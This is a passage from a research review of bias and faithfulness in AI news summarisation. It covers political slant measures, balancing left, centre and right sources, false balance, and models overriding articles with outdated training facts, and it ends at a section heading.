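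In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (December 2025), Zhang, Mao and Cambria measured political slant without using labels. They found 1,018 events that left, centre and right outlets had all covered, and asked four models for a neutral summary of each centre report. They turned each text into an embedding and compared the summary with the left and right reports on the same event. A summary counted as leaning right if it was more similar to the right report than to the left one.

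Most summaries were about equally similar to the left-leaning and right-leaning articles. The largest difference between models was 0.005 in cosine similarity, with Gemini 2.5 Flash further to the right than GPT-4o mini. With a thousand events, that difference is statistically significant but too small to matter to a reader. Embeddings also mostly reflect what a text is about, so two reports of the same vote will look alike even if one celebrates it and the other condemns it. And since Zhang and colleagues did not report how close the centre articles were to each side, their results can rank the models but can't show whether summarising changed the slant.

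However, an earlier study, *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (2025), used 20,344 articles on five disputed US issues and found that several well-known models leaned towards the Democrats. The studies differ in their articles, models and measures, so the contrast doesn't prove that newer models are more neutral.

### How far to trust the slant labels

Nearly all of these results rely on a model to label slant, and that model may be politically biased itself. Xia and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's labels with one person's for 25 articles and their 75 summaries. The labels matched 80% of the time for ideology, 92% for stance towards Democrats, 82% for stance towards Republicans, 80% for anger and 74% for fear.

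The model agreed with the human labels nearly as often as two human annotators agreed with each other, which was on 79%, 93% and 86% of texts for the three political labels. But labelling every text "centre" would have matched about two thirds of the ideology labels, if the sample resembled the whole collection. A hundred texts are also too few to check the rare labels, such as pro-Republican, and the most disputed finding depends on those labels.

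A second judge would help only partly, because models can agree and still share a fault. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) had five models label 10,000 news programmes and found that the choice of model did not change its conclusions. But most of the commercial models Kennedy and colleagues tested agreed closely with one another about which articles were left or right, and all of them chose "centre" too often. The direction of a model's errors can also depend on the subject. When Zhang and colleagues asked their four models to classify articles, all four erred towards the right on elections, and three erred towards the left on race.

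A judge that tends to miss slant would understate it in both articles and summaries. If it also mistook the even style of machine-written text for political neutrality, it would overstate how much the browsers reduced the slant. Comparing the judge's labels with people's, separately for articles and summaries, would show whether this happened, but the audit gives only combined figures.

### Whether toning down is neutral

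The argument for toning down partisan and negative news is that it does harm. Xia and colleagues cite research linking such news to polarisation, hostility towards the other party, lower well-being and avoidance of news. Many readers also reach an article through a link without knowing the outlet's politics, and a plainer summary gives them less slant to allow for.

Liscio and colleagues disagree. They argue that journalists choose or quote morally charged words for a reason, and that a summary should preserve the judgment along with the facts. On this view, the campaign groups' strong condemnation of the climate plan was part of the news, and "criticised" understates it.

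The objection is strongest when alarm is justified. Suppose inspectors find lead in Aldmouth's tap water, and the local paper quotes a doctor telling parents to stop using it at once. If a summary says only that officials are reviewing water quality after a test, it is calmer and would count as an improvement under the audit's measure of fear, but a parent who read only the summary might keep using the tap.

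Criticism of politicians raises the same problem. Under the audit's instructions, GPT-5.2 should count a report as negative towards a party if it highlights the party's failures or controversies in a critical way. A summary can therefore be rated more neutral for leaving out a real failure, and the measure doesn't distinguish this from removing an insult.

Whether a cut harms a summary depends largely on whose words it removes. Dropping a reporter's own "reckless" from a news report removes an opinion readers may not have wanted, but dropping a doctor's warning or an inspector's finding removes part of the event. The audit's ideology label partly accounts for this difference, because the judge is told to ignore views that the writer merely quotes. The labels for party stance, anger and fear have no such rule, so the reduction in ideological slant is more clearly an improvement than the large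 fall in anger.

When Liscio and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B a list of an article's charged words to keep, online raters judged that the summaries preserved the article's moral framing slightly better (3.33 on a five-point scale, up from 3.15). But such prompts could also lead the model to add moral language to passages that had been neutral.

The benefits to readers are uncertain too, since the audit measured only texts. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested liberal headlines on conservative readers. Changing only the surface wording had no effect on them, although it had affected all six OpenAI models that played the part of readers. A deeper reframing made the headlines seem more trustworthy and complete to conservatives without putting liberals off. Replacing "reckless" with a milder word may therefore improve a model's rating of a text without changing the mind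 of a reader who distrusts the outlet.

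## How models balance several outlets covering the same event

A model summarising several articles has to choose whose facts and wording to keep, and its summary can be faithful in every sentence while representing only one outlet. *NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Democrats in the US House of Representatives had requested documents from 81 people and organisations close to Donald Trump. A left-leaning outlet reported an investigation into possible obstruction of justice, while a right-leaning one wrote that desperate Democrats were launching another probe because the last had failed. The researchers gave both reports, and one from a centrist outlet, to LexRank, an older program that copies whole sentences. It selected two sentences from the right-leaning article that called the Democrats desperate and the earlier Russia investigation a waste of money. Both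 sentences are in the source, so they would pass a faithfulness check, but the summary omits the request for documents.

In this section, neutrality means balancing several sources. Researchers have mostly interpreted this as giving left- and right-leaning sources equal weight. Although that is easy to measure, it is difficult to justify when one side has its facts wrong.

### The balanced-input test

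In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) gave 13 open models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles about the same event, in random order, and asked for one comprehensive summary. The articles came from FairNews, their collection of 742 full articles on 181 events, where each article's leaning comes from its publisher's AllSides rating. A classifier trained to recognise political leaning then labelled the summaries. If a model balances its sources, about a third of its output should fall under each label.

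One example concerns possible pardons in the Russia investigation. The left-leaning material covered a bill to deter Trump from granting them, the centrist material covered the prosecutor's case against Paul Manafort, and the right-leaning material covered Rudy Giuliani's defence of the president's power to pardon. One summary focused on Giuliani's defence and Trump's complaints, and was 15% left, 20% centre and 65% right, equivalent to 3, 4 and 13 sentences in a summary of 20.

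The simplest score is the gap between the largest and smallest shares, here 65 − 15 = 50 percentage points. A second score, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the shares have moved from even thirds, counting left to centre and centre to right as one step each. Here, 18.3 points must move from left to centre and 31.7 from centre to right, which also makes 50. The two scores match because the centre's share lies between the others. When the centre loses text to both sides, the gap is larger than the distance.

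These are the average shares for each model, with the gap worked out from them:

| Model | Left | Centre | Right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41.4% | 21.1% | 37.5% | 20.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.3% | 7.2% | 62.5% | 55.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.8% | 18.0% | 55.3% | 37.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% | 56.3 |
| Llama 3 1B | 30.7% | 19.9% | 49.5% | 29.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 37.4% | 6.2% | 56.4% | 50.2 |
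| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 6.8% | 54.0% | 47.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.2% | 5.3% | 56.4% | 51.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54.1% | 6.5% | 39.4% | 47.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48.3% | 4.1% | 47.5% | 44.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.0% | 8.2% | 47.8% | 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 45.6% | 5.5% | 48.9% | 43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.6% | 22.3% | 51.1% | 28.8 |

Every model gave the centre much less than a third. The larger Gemma models, all the Llama models and the largest Qwen model leaned right, while the smallest Qwen model leaned left. Size had no consistent effect. The smallest model came closest to even thirds in the Gemma and Llama families, but the largest did in the Qwen family. Huang and colleagues recommend medium-sized models based on five measures taken together, including how many of the people and organisations in the articles a summary names, but this test alone does not support that advice.

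A model's average can also be balanced when its individual summaries are not. Gemma 3 1B has the most balanced average in the table, but the gap within its summaries averaged 54 points across all FairNews events. Many summaries apparently leaned one way or the other, and these leanings partly cancelled out.

The apparent loss of centrist material may be partly an artefact of how leaning was measured. The input articles take their publisher's rating, while a classifier labels the summaries from their text. If the classifier seldom labels anything as centre, even a balanced summary will seem to have lost its centrist material. Running the classifier on the input articles as well would show how much of the effect is real. The differences between models are more trustworthy, since the same classifier labelled all their summaries. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include none of the commercial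 ones behind the main chat assistants, so the direction of their lean is weak evidence about products in use now.

Huang and colleagues also tested four prompts for correcting the imbalance, using the medium-sized models. They told the model to avoid political bias, told it that it was an unbiased assistant, gave it a list of steps for representing each side, or named each article's publisher and its leaning. No prompt helped on every measure. The list of steps gave the most consistent results, and naming the publishers lowered the general quality of the summaries the most. In all three families, prompting for fairness led the models to mention fewer of the people and organisations in the articles, and it barely changed how faithfully they conveyed the articles' tone towards those they did mention.

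Letting the largest model in each family pick the fairest of several summaries worked no better. It narrowed the gap for Llama, changed little for Qwen and made Gemma's results worse on most measures. Article order made no significant difference in any of 195 comparisons between a random order and one that put a particular side first.

Calmer wording does not restore balance either. In another summary of the pardons story, the model toned down Giuliani's remarks, and the share of neutral sentences rose from 38% in the articles to 44%. But 56% of that summary was right-leaning and only 11% left-leaning.

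### Training a summariser to be neutral

Another approach is to train a model on examples of balanced summaries. AllSides publishes left, centre and right reports of an event side by side, with a neutral roundup by its own editors. Lee and colleagues collected 3,564 such sets and trained BART to write the roundup from the three articles. Their best version, NeuS-Title, writes a neutral headline before the summary, because they found that headlines reveal an outlet's slant especially clearly.

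The score adds up the arousal (emotional intensity) ratings of the words in a summary that a published word list rates as clearly positive or negative, leaving out any that appear in the editors' roundup. This exclusion means that a report of a bombing is not penalized for the word "bombing". In 50 pairs of summaries, people found the higher-scoring one more biased 80% of the time. But longer texts tend to score higher because the score is a sum. The score also cannot detect a one-sided choice of facts in bland language.

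The source articles scored 10.40. A BART model trained to merge news reports, but not to be neutral, scored 8.61, partly because it made up partisan material. For example, given a report that Trump had attacked a "phony" BuzzFeed story, it added invented tweets about the "fake news media". Training on the AllSides roundups brought the score down to 2.85, and NeuS-Title reached 2.53.

This last gain came with a drop in faithfulness. On an automatic question-answering check, NeuS-Title scored 46.0%, compared with 58.5% for the version without headlines. In the example of the 81 document requests, its summary was even in tone but attributed the requests to the House Intelligence Committee, when they had come from the Judiciary Committee.

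Bang, Lee and Fung (2023), in *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss*, added a second training goal. A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible, and theirs has two parts:

L = L(summary) + λ × L(polarity)

The first part of the loss is large when the model assigns a low probability to the editors' roundup. The second part is large when the model, given one side's article, assigns a low probability to the other side's article on the same event. The weight λ sets how much the second part counts. A model cannot predict what only the other outlet reported, so the easiest way to reduce the second part is to concentrate on what the two articles share. Training runs in both directions, from the left-leaning article to the right-leaning one and the reverse.

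The best version lowered the bias score to 1.78. Human raters found its summaries less biased than NeuS-Title's in 53% of comparisons and equally biased in 23%. Training in only one direction raised the score to between 2.3 and 2.5, and the summaries tended to adopt one side's slant.

One example raises doubts about what the score rewards. The articles covered Trump's 2020 visit to a damaged church near the White House. The left-leaning headline said that officers had fired tear gas at peaceful protesters to clear the way for a photo opportunity, and the right-leaning one said that Trump had paid homage to a church burned in riots. The centrist headline also led with the tear gas, and the editors' headline mentioned that the protesters had been dispersed. The model wrote "Trump Visits Church Burned in George Floyd Protests." Bang and colleagues present this as their best result because it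 replaces "riots" with "protests". The wording is neutral, but the headline uses the facts the right-leaning outlet chose and omits the tear gas.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints*, trained a BART model called NeutraSum with two extra losses. Both use embeddings. If s stands for the event being summarised, l for a batch of left-leaning articles and r for a batch of right-leaning ones, the equal-distance loss is

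L = |sim(s, l) − sim(s, r)|

where sim is cosine similarity. If s has a similarity of 0.7 to the left-leaning articles and 0.5 to the right-leaning ones, the loss is 0.2, and it falls to zero when the two are equal. But a text can be equally far from both sides because it has nothing to do with either. A contrastive loss therefore also pulls s towards the editors' roundup and pushes it away from both batches.

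These losses are loosely linked to the summary a reader sees. The batches come from a separate collection on many subjects, so the losses may require a story about abortion to be represented midway between articles on taxes and immigration. Also, s is the encoding of the three input articles, computed before the model writes the summary.

NeutraSum's measured benefit over NeuS-Title was small. On a measure of emotional intensity that counts only words expressing an attitude to the main subject, the source articles scored 2.44, NeuS-Title 1.81, NeutraSum 1.72 and the editors' roundups 1.48. Removing either of NeutraSum's new losses raised its score only to 1.74 or 1.77.

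The researchers also gave the models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places respondents on an economic axis and a social one. They concede that it measures a model's general disposition, not the bias of any particular summary, and their results show little connection between the two. NeuS-Title and a BART model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles landed on exactly the same point of the compass, although the second model's summaries were more emotional (1.98 against 1.81). A model could also give left-wing answers to a questionnaire and still summarise three articles fairly.

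Training a model for balance can lead it to add opposing views that the articles don't contain. NeutraSum's summary of a court ruling on the Texas abortion ban ended with the claim that supporters thought the law was necessary to protect women's health, while opponents thought it did not go far enough. Liu, Luo and colleagues praise this sentence for conveying both sides. Neither view appears in the three input texts printed beside it, and the second wrongly implies that opponents of the ban wanted a stricter one.

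### When one side is wrong

The main objection to equal treatment is false balance, the "both-sidesism" that Fisher and colleagues warned about. Suppose the first Aldmouth newspaper misprints the petition's size as 12,000 signatures, and a second gives the correct figure of 1,200. A summary saying that estimates range from 1,200 to 12,000 treats both papers equally, but it presents a typing error as a real disagreement.

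One reply is to reserve equal treatment for disputes about values. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer as one that wins equal approval from both sides, and as much of it as possible. They had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 disputed issues. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph did best, with approval from the two sides differing by less than 5% on average. These answers also lost less than 10% in approval relative to answers that took the rater's side. The researchers deliberately asked about matters such as support for carbon taxes, not about whether the climate is changing.

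That distinction is sound, but one news story usually contains both kinds of dispute, such as whether Aldmouth's charge is fair (a question of values) and how many people signed the petition (a question of fact). A summariser would have to sort the claims before deciding how to treat each one.

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) proposes a method that balances the documents by stance and then warns the model that they may still be lopsided. The prompt instructs the model not to accept a conclusion just because a document is longer or more forceful, to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally, and to report disagreement where a question is genuinely contested. This should help when one outlet's coverage is merely longer or more forceful. It helps less with the petition, because neither newspaper explains where its number came from.

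Models do not seem to resort to false balance as soon as someone expresses doubt. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), three models held to the scientific consensus when users voiced scepticism, and Llama asserted it more strongly than before. Responding to a sceptical user is different from summarising articles that disagree, though.

If a summariser cannot tell who is right, it can say who claims what. Ordinary faithfulness scores give it no reason to, because they accept a claim if any one document supports it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, instead check each claim against every document separately. They report the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict, and also a ratio for each claim:

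contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

If one Aldmouth paper reports 12,000 signatures and two report 1,200, the claim that 12,000 people signed scores 2/3 and the claim that 1,200 signed scores 1/3, where lower is better. The sentence "One newspaper reported 12,000 signatures and two reported 1,200" scores zero, because a document counts as supporting a claim if it supports part of it. The measure therefore rewards attribution but doesn't assess which number is correct.

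Recent models rarely attribute claims to their sources enough to balance conflicting accounts well. On 100 contested questions with conflicting web passages, 51% of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims conflicted with at least one passage but had support from another. The stronger of two prompts asking for balance lowered this rate to 50%. It also lowered GPT-5.4 Nano's rate from 53% to 51%, but raised Qwen3-32B's from 54% to 56%.

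### Trusting sources that others corroborate

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) describes a method meant to remove unreliable sources before the model writes the final summary. To judge a source, the method drafts a summary from other sources and splits it into claims, so the source can't influence the claims it is judged on. A model then records whether each source supports, contradicts or ignores each claim. The method drops sources that score too low, and the model summarises the rest.

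A simple count of agreements would reward any group that repeats the same thing. The method therefore subtracts a second count. For sources i and j, and three different claims k, l and m, the score is

(1 if i and j agree on claim k, otherwise 0) − (1 if i's stance on l matches j's stance on m, otherwise 0)

averaged over the claims and the other sources. Two careful newspapers will both support the true claims and reject the false ones, so they agree far more often on the same claim than on mismatched ones. Two websites that contradict everything agree every time in both counts, and their score is 1 − 1 = 0.

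In the main tests, each question came with four reliable sources, one correct source with little detail, one with a plausible wrong answer, and one with hidden instructions to the model. Ordinary summaries answered 25% of questions correctly in one collection and 16% in the other. Keeping only claims that a majority of sources supported raised this to 39% and 38%, and the new method reached 72% and 77%. When the researchers added four sources that contradicted every claim, majority scoring ranked the source with hidden instructions above the truthful ones, while the new method scored the four added sources near zero.

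These tests suit the method better than news would. The four reliable sources were bound to agree because they were paraphrases of the same correct answer. The mathematical guarantees also assume that sources make mistakes independently, whereas news outlets often rewrite the same agency report. If two more papers copy the Aldmouth article, two more sources will support its extra zero, and the method will favor that figure over the one from the paper that counted the signatures. An outlet with an exclusive story is also at a disadvantage, because its score falls when it says little about the claims other outlets make.

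Dropping a source also removes its point of view. A partisan newspaper that gets several facts wrong may be the only one to quote shopkeepers, and a summary without it would be more accurate but less balanced. Jiang and colleagues put the method's cost at about seven US cents per question and suggest running it on a sample of searches to build a record of which sources are reliable.

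## When an article contradicts or goes beyond what the model learned

An article can contradict what a model learned in training. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested how summarisation models handle news from after their training. In one example, CNN reported in 2021 on President Joe Biden's efforts to speed up coronavirus vaccinations, and a model called PEGASUS wrote in its summary that "Vice President Joe Biden" had signed executive orders on the subject. Biden's vice presidency had ended in January 2017, so the title was an outdated hallucination, an unsupported statement that used to be true.

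### How an old fact gets into a new summary

PEGASUS, a model from 2020, was pretrained on a very large collection of general text and then fine-tuned on pairs of articles and summaries. Neither dataset included news from after 2019. The pairs for this version came from CNN and the Daily Mail between 2007 and 2015, and Biden was vice president for most of that time.

At the start of the sentence about Biden, the article made "President" likely and the training data made "Vice" likely. Once the model had picked "Vice", the next words, "President Joe Biden", fitted both the article and the training data, so they were unlikely to reveal the mistake.

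The same model also summarised a 2015 CNN article about a trip Biden took to Iowa, and correctly called him the vice president. The model would probably have used that title from its training alone, so the summary doesn't show that the title came from the article. Cheang and colleagues make the same objection to the standard news collections, whose articles date from the same years as the training data.

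*Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by comparing how a fine-tuned model predicted the words of a summary with and without the article, and how a model with no fine-tuning predicted them without it. For some words, removing the article changed the predictions little. When only the fine-tuned model could predict these words without the article, they tended to belong to phrases that were very common in XSum, the BBC collection used for fine-tuning. When only the model without fine-tuning could predict them, it had probably memorised the article and its summary during pretraining.

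Other researchers have identified some attention heads (components that carry information from one position in a text to another) that mostly promote information from the prompt, and others that mostly promote information from the model's memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reviews later experiments showing that these heads can switch roles when the conflict between prompt and memory changes slightly. Adjusting a single head is therefore not a dependable way to make a model keep to the article.

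### A test built from changes of office

TempoSum, a benchmark built by Cheang and colleagues, uses real articles that should conflict with what a model learned in training. To find them, the researchers used Wikidata, which stores facts in three parts, such as (Joe Biden, position held, Vice President of the United States). They listed facts about offices that had changed after 2019, assuming that models of that generation could not have learned of the change. They then collected articles that mentioned both the person and the office, and whose reference summary mentioned at least one of them. This produced 2,260 BBC articles and 3,250 CNN articles from 2020 to 2022, along with older articles for comparison.

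Four of the researchers labelled summaries of 150 new and 150 old articles from each outlet, with two people reading each summary. They looked up unsupported content on Wikipedia and labelled it outdated if it had been true before the article appeared, factual if it was true when the article appeared, and non-verifiable if they could not confirm it for any date. In a summary of an article from Biden's presidency, "Vice President Joe Biden" is outdated, while "US President Joe Biden" is a factual hallucination if the article never mentions the US.

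The table shows the share of summaries of the 2020–2022 articles that contain any hallucination, and the share that contain an outdated one. The researchers applied CLIFF and ENT, two methods for making a summariser more faithful, to PEGASUS.

| Model | BBC, any | BBC, outdated | CNN, any | CNN, outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 61.11% | 39.81% | 10.24% | 3.94% |
| PEGASUS with CLIFF | 41.67% | 25.00% | 18.11% | 6.30% |
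| PEGASUS with ENT | 61.11% | 44.44% | 40.94% | 3.94% |

These percentages apparently leave out the summaries on which the two readers disagreed. They correspond to whole numbers of summaries out of 108 for the BBC and 127 for CNN, not out of 150, and the readers agreed on about that many (72% of the new BBC articles and 85% of the new CNN ones). The percentages also cover only articles about people whose office had changed, so the error rate on ordinary news from the same years was probably lower.

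### Why the BBC summaries were worse

Nearly 40% of the BBC summaries contained something outdated, compared with about 4% of the CNN ones. The fine-tuning data is probably the main reason. For the BBC test, PEGASUS was fine-tuned on XSum, whose reference summaries train a model to add details that the article lacks. The CNN and Daily Mail summaries mostly reuse the article's wording, so a model fine-tuned on them learns to copy.

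One error points to XSum in particular. PEGASUS summarized a 2020 BBC article about Prime Minister Boris Johnson speaking on the lockdown, but wrote "Prime Minister David Cameron", although the article named Johnson. Cameron had left office in 2016, but XSum's articles run from 2010 to 2017, and he was prime minister for most of that time. A model that was only a little out of date would more likely have named Theresa May, who served between Cameron and Johnson. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to write "David Cameron" after "Prime Minister", regardless of the article's content.

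They also blame pretraining, but the evidence for this is weaker. A model with no pretraining, fine-tuned on the same BBC pairs, produced outdated hallucinations in 33.33% of summaries, compared with 39.81% for PEGASUS, a difference of seven summaries out of 108. The model without pretraining can only have learned its outdated facts from XSum, so most of the problem can arise without pretraining. Pretraining also greatly reduced the share of BBC summaries with non-verifiable content, from 67.59% to 24.07%.

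CLIFF trains a summariser to tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. On the BBC articles, it lowered the number of outdated summaries from 43 to 27. On the CNN articles, that number rose from 5 to 8, which could easily be chance, but the number of summaries with any hallucination rose from 13 to 23, which is less likely to be. ENT encourages a model to copy names from the article, and it did not help on either outlet. Cheang and colleagues suspect this is because the software that finds the names misses titles such as "the prime minister", and these titles were what had changed.

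Automatic checks were also poor at finding the errors. On the new articles, the correlation with human judgments was 0.14 for the BBC and 0.24 for CNN using FactCC, the entailment-based check, and 0.32 and 0.38 using QAFactEval, which compares answers to questions. The checks were not much better on old news, so there is little sign that unfamiliar news made them weaker. QAFactEval's correlations on the old articles were 0.41 for the BBC and 0.30 for CNN.

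### Swapping one name

Comparing old and new articles cannot isolate the effect of a conflict between an article and what the model learned, because the topics in the news also change. Many of the articles from 2020 to 2022 are about the COVID-19 pandemic, which no earlier article mentions. A cleaner experiment changes a single fact in an article and leaves the rest the same.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced this method for models that answer questions from a passage. In one example, the passage states that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. The researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US had fought in the First World War. A model that relies on the passage should now answer "Taiwan", but theirs still answered "Germany". They used only questions that the model had answered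 correctly before the swap, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

original answers / (original answers + swapped answers)

The models were versions of T5, which Google released in 2019. One trained on general questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, while another trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. The highest rates were for questions seen in training. Larger versions had higher ratios, from under 15% for the smallest to at least 50% for the largest on familiar questions.

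T5 also relied more on memory when fewer of its training passages contained the answer. A search program usually chose these passages, and it did not always find ones with the answer. XSum's articles have similar gaps, so this finding supports the explanation for the high BBC error rate.

Swapping can also make a passage odd. People rated 84% of the swapped passages as grammatical, compared with 98% of the originals. They also found the intended answer less often in the swapped passages (82% compared with 91%), so bad passages probably caused some of the models' failures.

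Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, applied the method to summaries. They replaced a name throughout an article and its reference summary, and measured how much less probable the right name became:

fall = P(original name | original article) − P(swapped name | swapped article)

Both probabilities are for the first token of the name, given the article and the preceding words of the reference summary. Suppose "London" becomes "Leeds" in the Aldmouth article, so the mayor now points to Leeds, which has no such charge. If a model gives "London" a probability of 0.95 with the original article but gives "Leeds" only 0.25 with the altered one, the fall is 0.70. For a model that took the name only from the article, the fall would be close to zero.

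For PEGASUS trained on XSum, the average fall was 0.734. Since no probability can be above 1, the swapped name's probability averaged at most 0.27, even though the name was in the article. On CNN and Daily Mail articles the fall was 0.451, so the difference between the two collections also appears when the swaps are artificial. These cases are deliberately hard, because Song and colleagues selected names for which the model already showed a large fall before fine-tuning. When they required only that the model before fine-tuning could guess the name without the article, the fall on XSum was 0.589.

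The researchers then added swapped articles to the training data, which reduced the fall on XSum from 0.734 to 0.132. An automatic score for faithfulness on ordinary articles hardly changed. When PEGASUS wrote whole summaries, swapping a name lowered that score by 2.43 points before the new training and by 1.20 afterwards. The benefit for whole summaries was therefore smaller than one would expect from the probabilities.

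Two other results complicate the explanation based on XSum. Removing training pairs whose summaries contained unsupported names only reduced the fall to 0.681, so those pairs account for a fairly small part of it. CLIFF left the fall almost unchanged at 0.727, although it had improved summaries of recent BBC news in TempoSum, which suggests that a model can be generally faithful and still do badly when an article contradicts what the model learned.

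### Little-known people

When an article is about an obscure person, the model usually has no stored fact for the article to contradict, but it may fill gaps in the article with guesses based on similar people. For example, a newspaper article about Kenji Mori, a councillor in Aldmouth, might not mention Mori's nationality. If the model writes "the Japanese councillor" in its summary, it has guessed the nationality from the name, and would be wrong if Mori were British.

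In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) traced this link between names and nationalities from pretraining to summaries. They concluded that steps which reduce the number of hallucinations do not change the types of bias in those that remain, so a summariser could make fewer errors that still follow the same stereotypes.

*AdvSumm* (2025) later tried to reduce the association by training BART to resist such biases, and compared the adapted version with plain BART on test articles with swapped nationalities. Plain BART hallucinated significantly more often than the adapted version when the substituted nationality was Asian, but the adapted version was slightly worse for a few pairs of countries, such as Great Britain and Japan.

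BART dates from 2019, so these results may not hold for current models. Many readers would notice an outdated title such as "Vice President Biden" in 2021, but few would notice if a model guessed the wrong nationality for a councillor they had never heard of.

### Whether current models still override the text

Researchers fine-tuned all of these older summarisers on a particular collection of articles or questions. Chat models from 2025 and 2026 have instead learned to follow written instructions, and they much less often replace information in a supplied text with what they learned in training.

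Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed a false sentence before each of 450 trivia questions. In one, an Assyrian king was the father of US senator Rand Paul. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Llama 4 Maverick did so less often, about 85% of the time overall and 72% for the best-known subjects. Longpre and colleagues had found that larger models relied more on memory, but that trend did not continue in these far larger models.

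The instruction had a very large effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the supplied document, and all five gave the false answer practically every time. When the instruction was to use their own knowledge, with the same sentence still in view, the rates changed as follows:

| Model | False answers when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% |
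| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% |

A request to summarise an article is much closer to the instruction to use only the document, so current models should normally keep the article's version of a fact. They may be less reliable if the fact has already come up in the conversation. When the models first answered a question from memory and then saw the false sentence, Claude adopted it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. For the best-known subjects, both rates were about 71%. Someone who asks a chatbot who holds an office and then pastes in an article naming a new holder may therefore get a worse summary than someone who starts with the article.

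These tests have two limits as evidence about news. First, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly without any document and Claude 52%, so the models often had no correct memory to override. However, they gave the document's answer just as often for the best-known subjects. Second, each question asked directly about the false fact. In a summary, a person's office is usually a passing detail in a sentence about something else, as it was in the sentence about Biden. A model could be more likely to fill in such a detail from memory.

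The models resisted more when the texts were longer and covered subjects they had mastered. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, took 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that five current models nearly always answered correctly, and had a language model write a document supporting a wrong answer to each. In multiple-choice tests with these documents, the models still adopted the wrong answer in most cases, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 often kept the correct one. All the models were least likely to accept claims from an older benchmark that plainly violate common sense. The models had to choose the correct answer rather than report what the document claimed, so resistance was a success in this test, but it would make a summary unfaithful.

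The browser audit is the closest evidence from real news. In its hand-checked sample, only one contradiction came from a browser correcting the article, and the audit does not list outdated facts as a cause of contradictions. But the articles were at least seven months old when the browsers summarised them. The browsers' models may already have trained on much of that news, in which case few articles would have contradicted what they had learned.

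No published study appears to have rerun TempoSum on models from 2025 or 2026. Repeating the test with its original articles would show little, because current models have trained on news from 2020 to 2022, including coverage of Biden's presidency. A useful rerun would need articles about changes of office that happened after each model's knowledge cutoff. Current models probably produce far fewer outdated hallucinations than PEGASUS did, but the evidence for this comes from trivia questions, generated documents and an audit that was not designed to test it.

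### Whether the reader learns of the conflict

A model can keep the article's version and tell the reader that it differs from what the model learned. In the multiple-choice tests by Luo and colleagues, only about a third of responses did this. GPT-5.4 mentioned the conflict most often. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, often noted it in their reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer, but not in the explanation they gave the user. Chat products often hide this reasoning from users.

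Luo and colleagues also put the false documents into realistic requests, such as updating a personal blog or drafting an official leaflet. The models pointed out the conflict nearly every time when the document was implausible, but only about 25% of the time when it was most plausible. Readers were therefore least likely to be warned about the errors that were hardest to notice. GPT-5.4 tended to carry out the request and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused requests with serious consequences.

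A warning is clearly useful for their false documents. The case is weaker for news, because when a recent article contradicts a model's memory of who holds an office, the article is usually right. In 2021, a summariser that flagged every mismatch would have wrongly warned readers that Biden was vice president, not president. It would also miss many errors in local news, such as the misprinted figure of 12,000 signatures on the Aldmouth petition, because no model has learned the correct number.

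A model's confidence does not reliably show which of its stored facts are out of date. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six open models with training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024 about heads of government, football coaches, company chairs and owners. One model, asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique. The researchers then tested methods for detecting facts that had changed since training. Methods based on confidence or on signs of a correct answer ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one 49% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

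A simple classifier trained to find changed facts from the numbers inside the model scored 83% to 95%. Elbadry and colleagues checked whether it was just reacting to the wording of the questions by giving identical questions to pairs of models with different training cutoffs. The classifier nearly always gave a higher score for the model whose training had ended before the change. The models therefore seem to contain information about which facts are likely to have changed, but their ordinary confidence does not reflect it. None of the questions came with an article, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier could catch outdated facts in summaries.

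Confidence may be a somewhat more useful warning sign when an article is present. Longpre and colleagues found that T5 became less confident after 74% of swaps on questions from its training data, but only 63% when it repeated its old answer, the error a warning would need to catch.

### Following a text that is out of date

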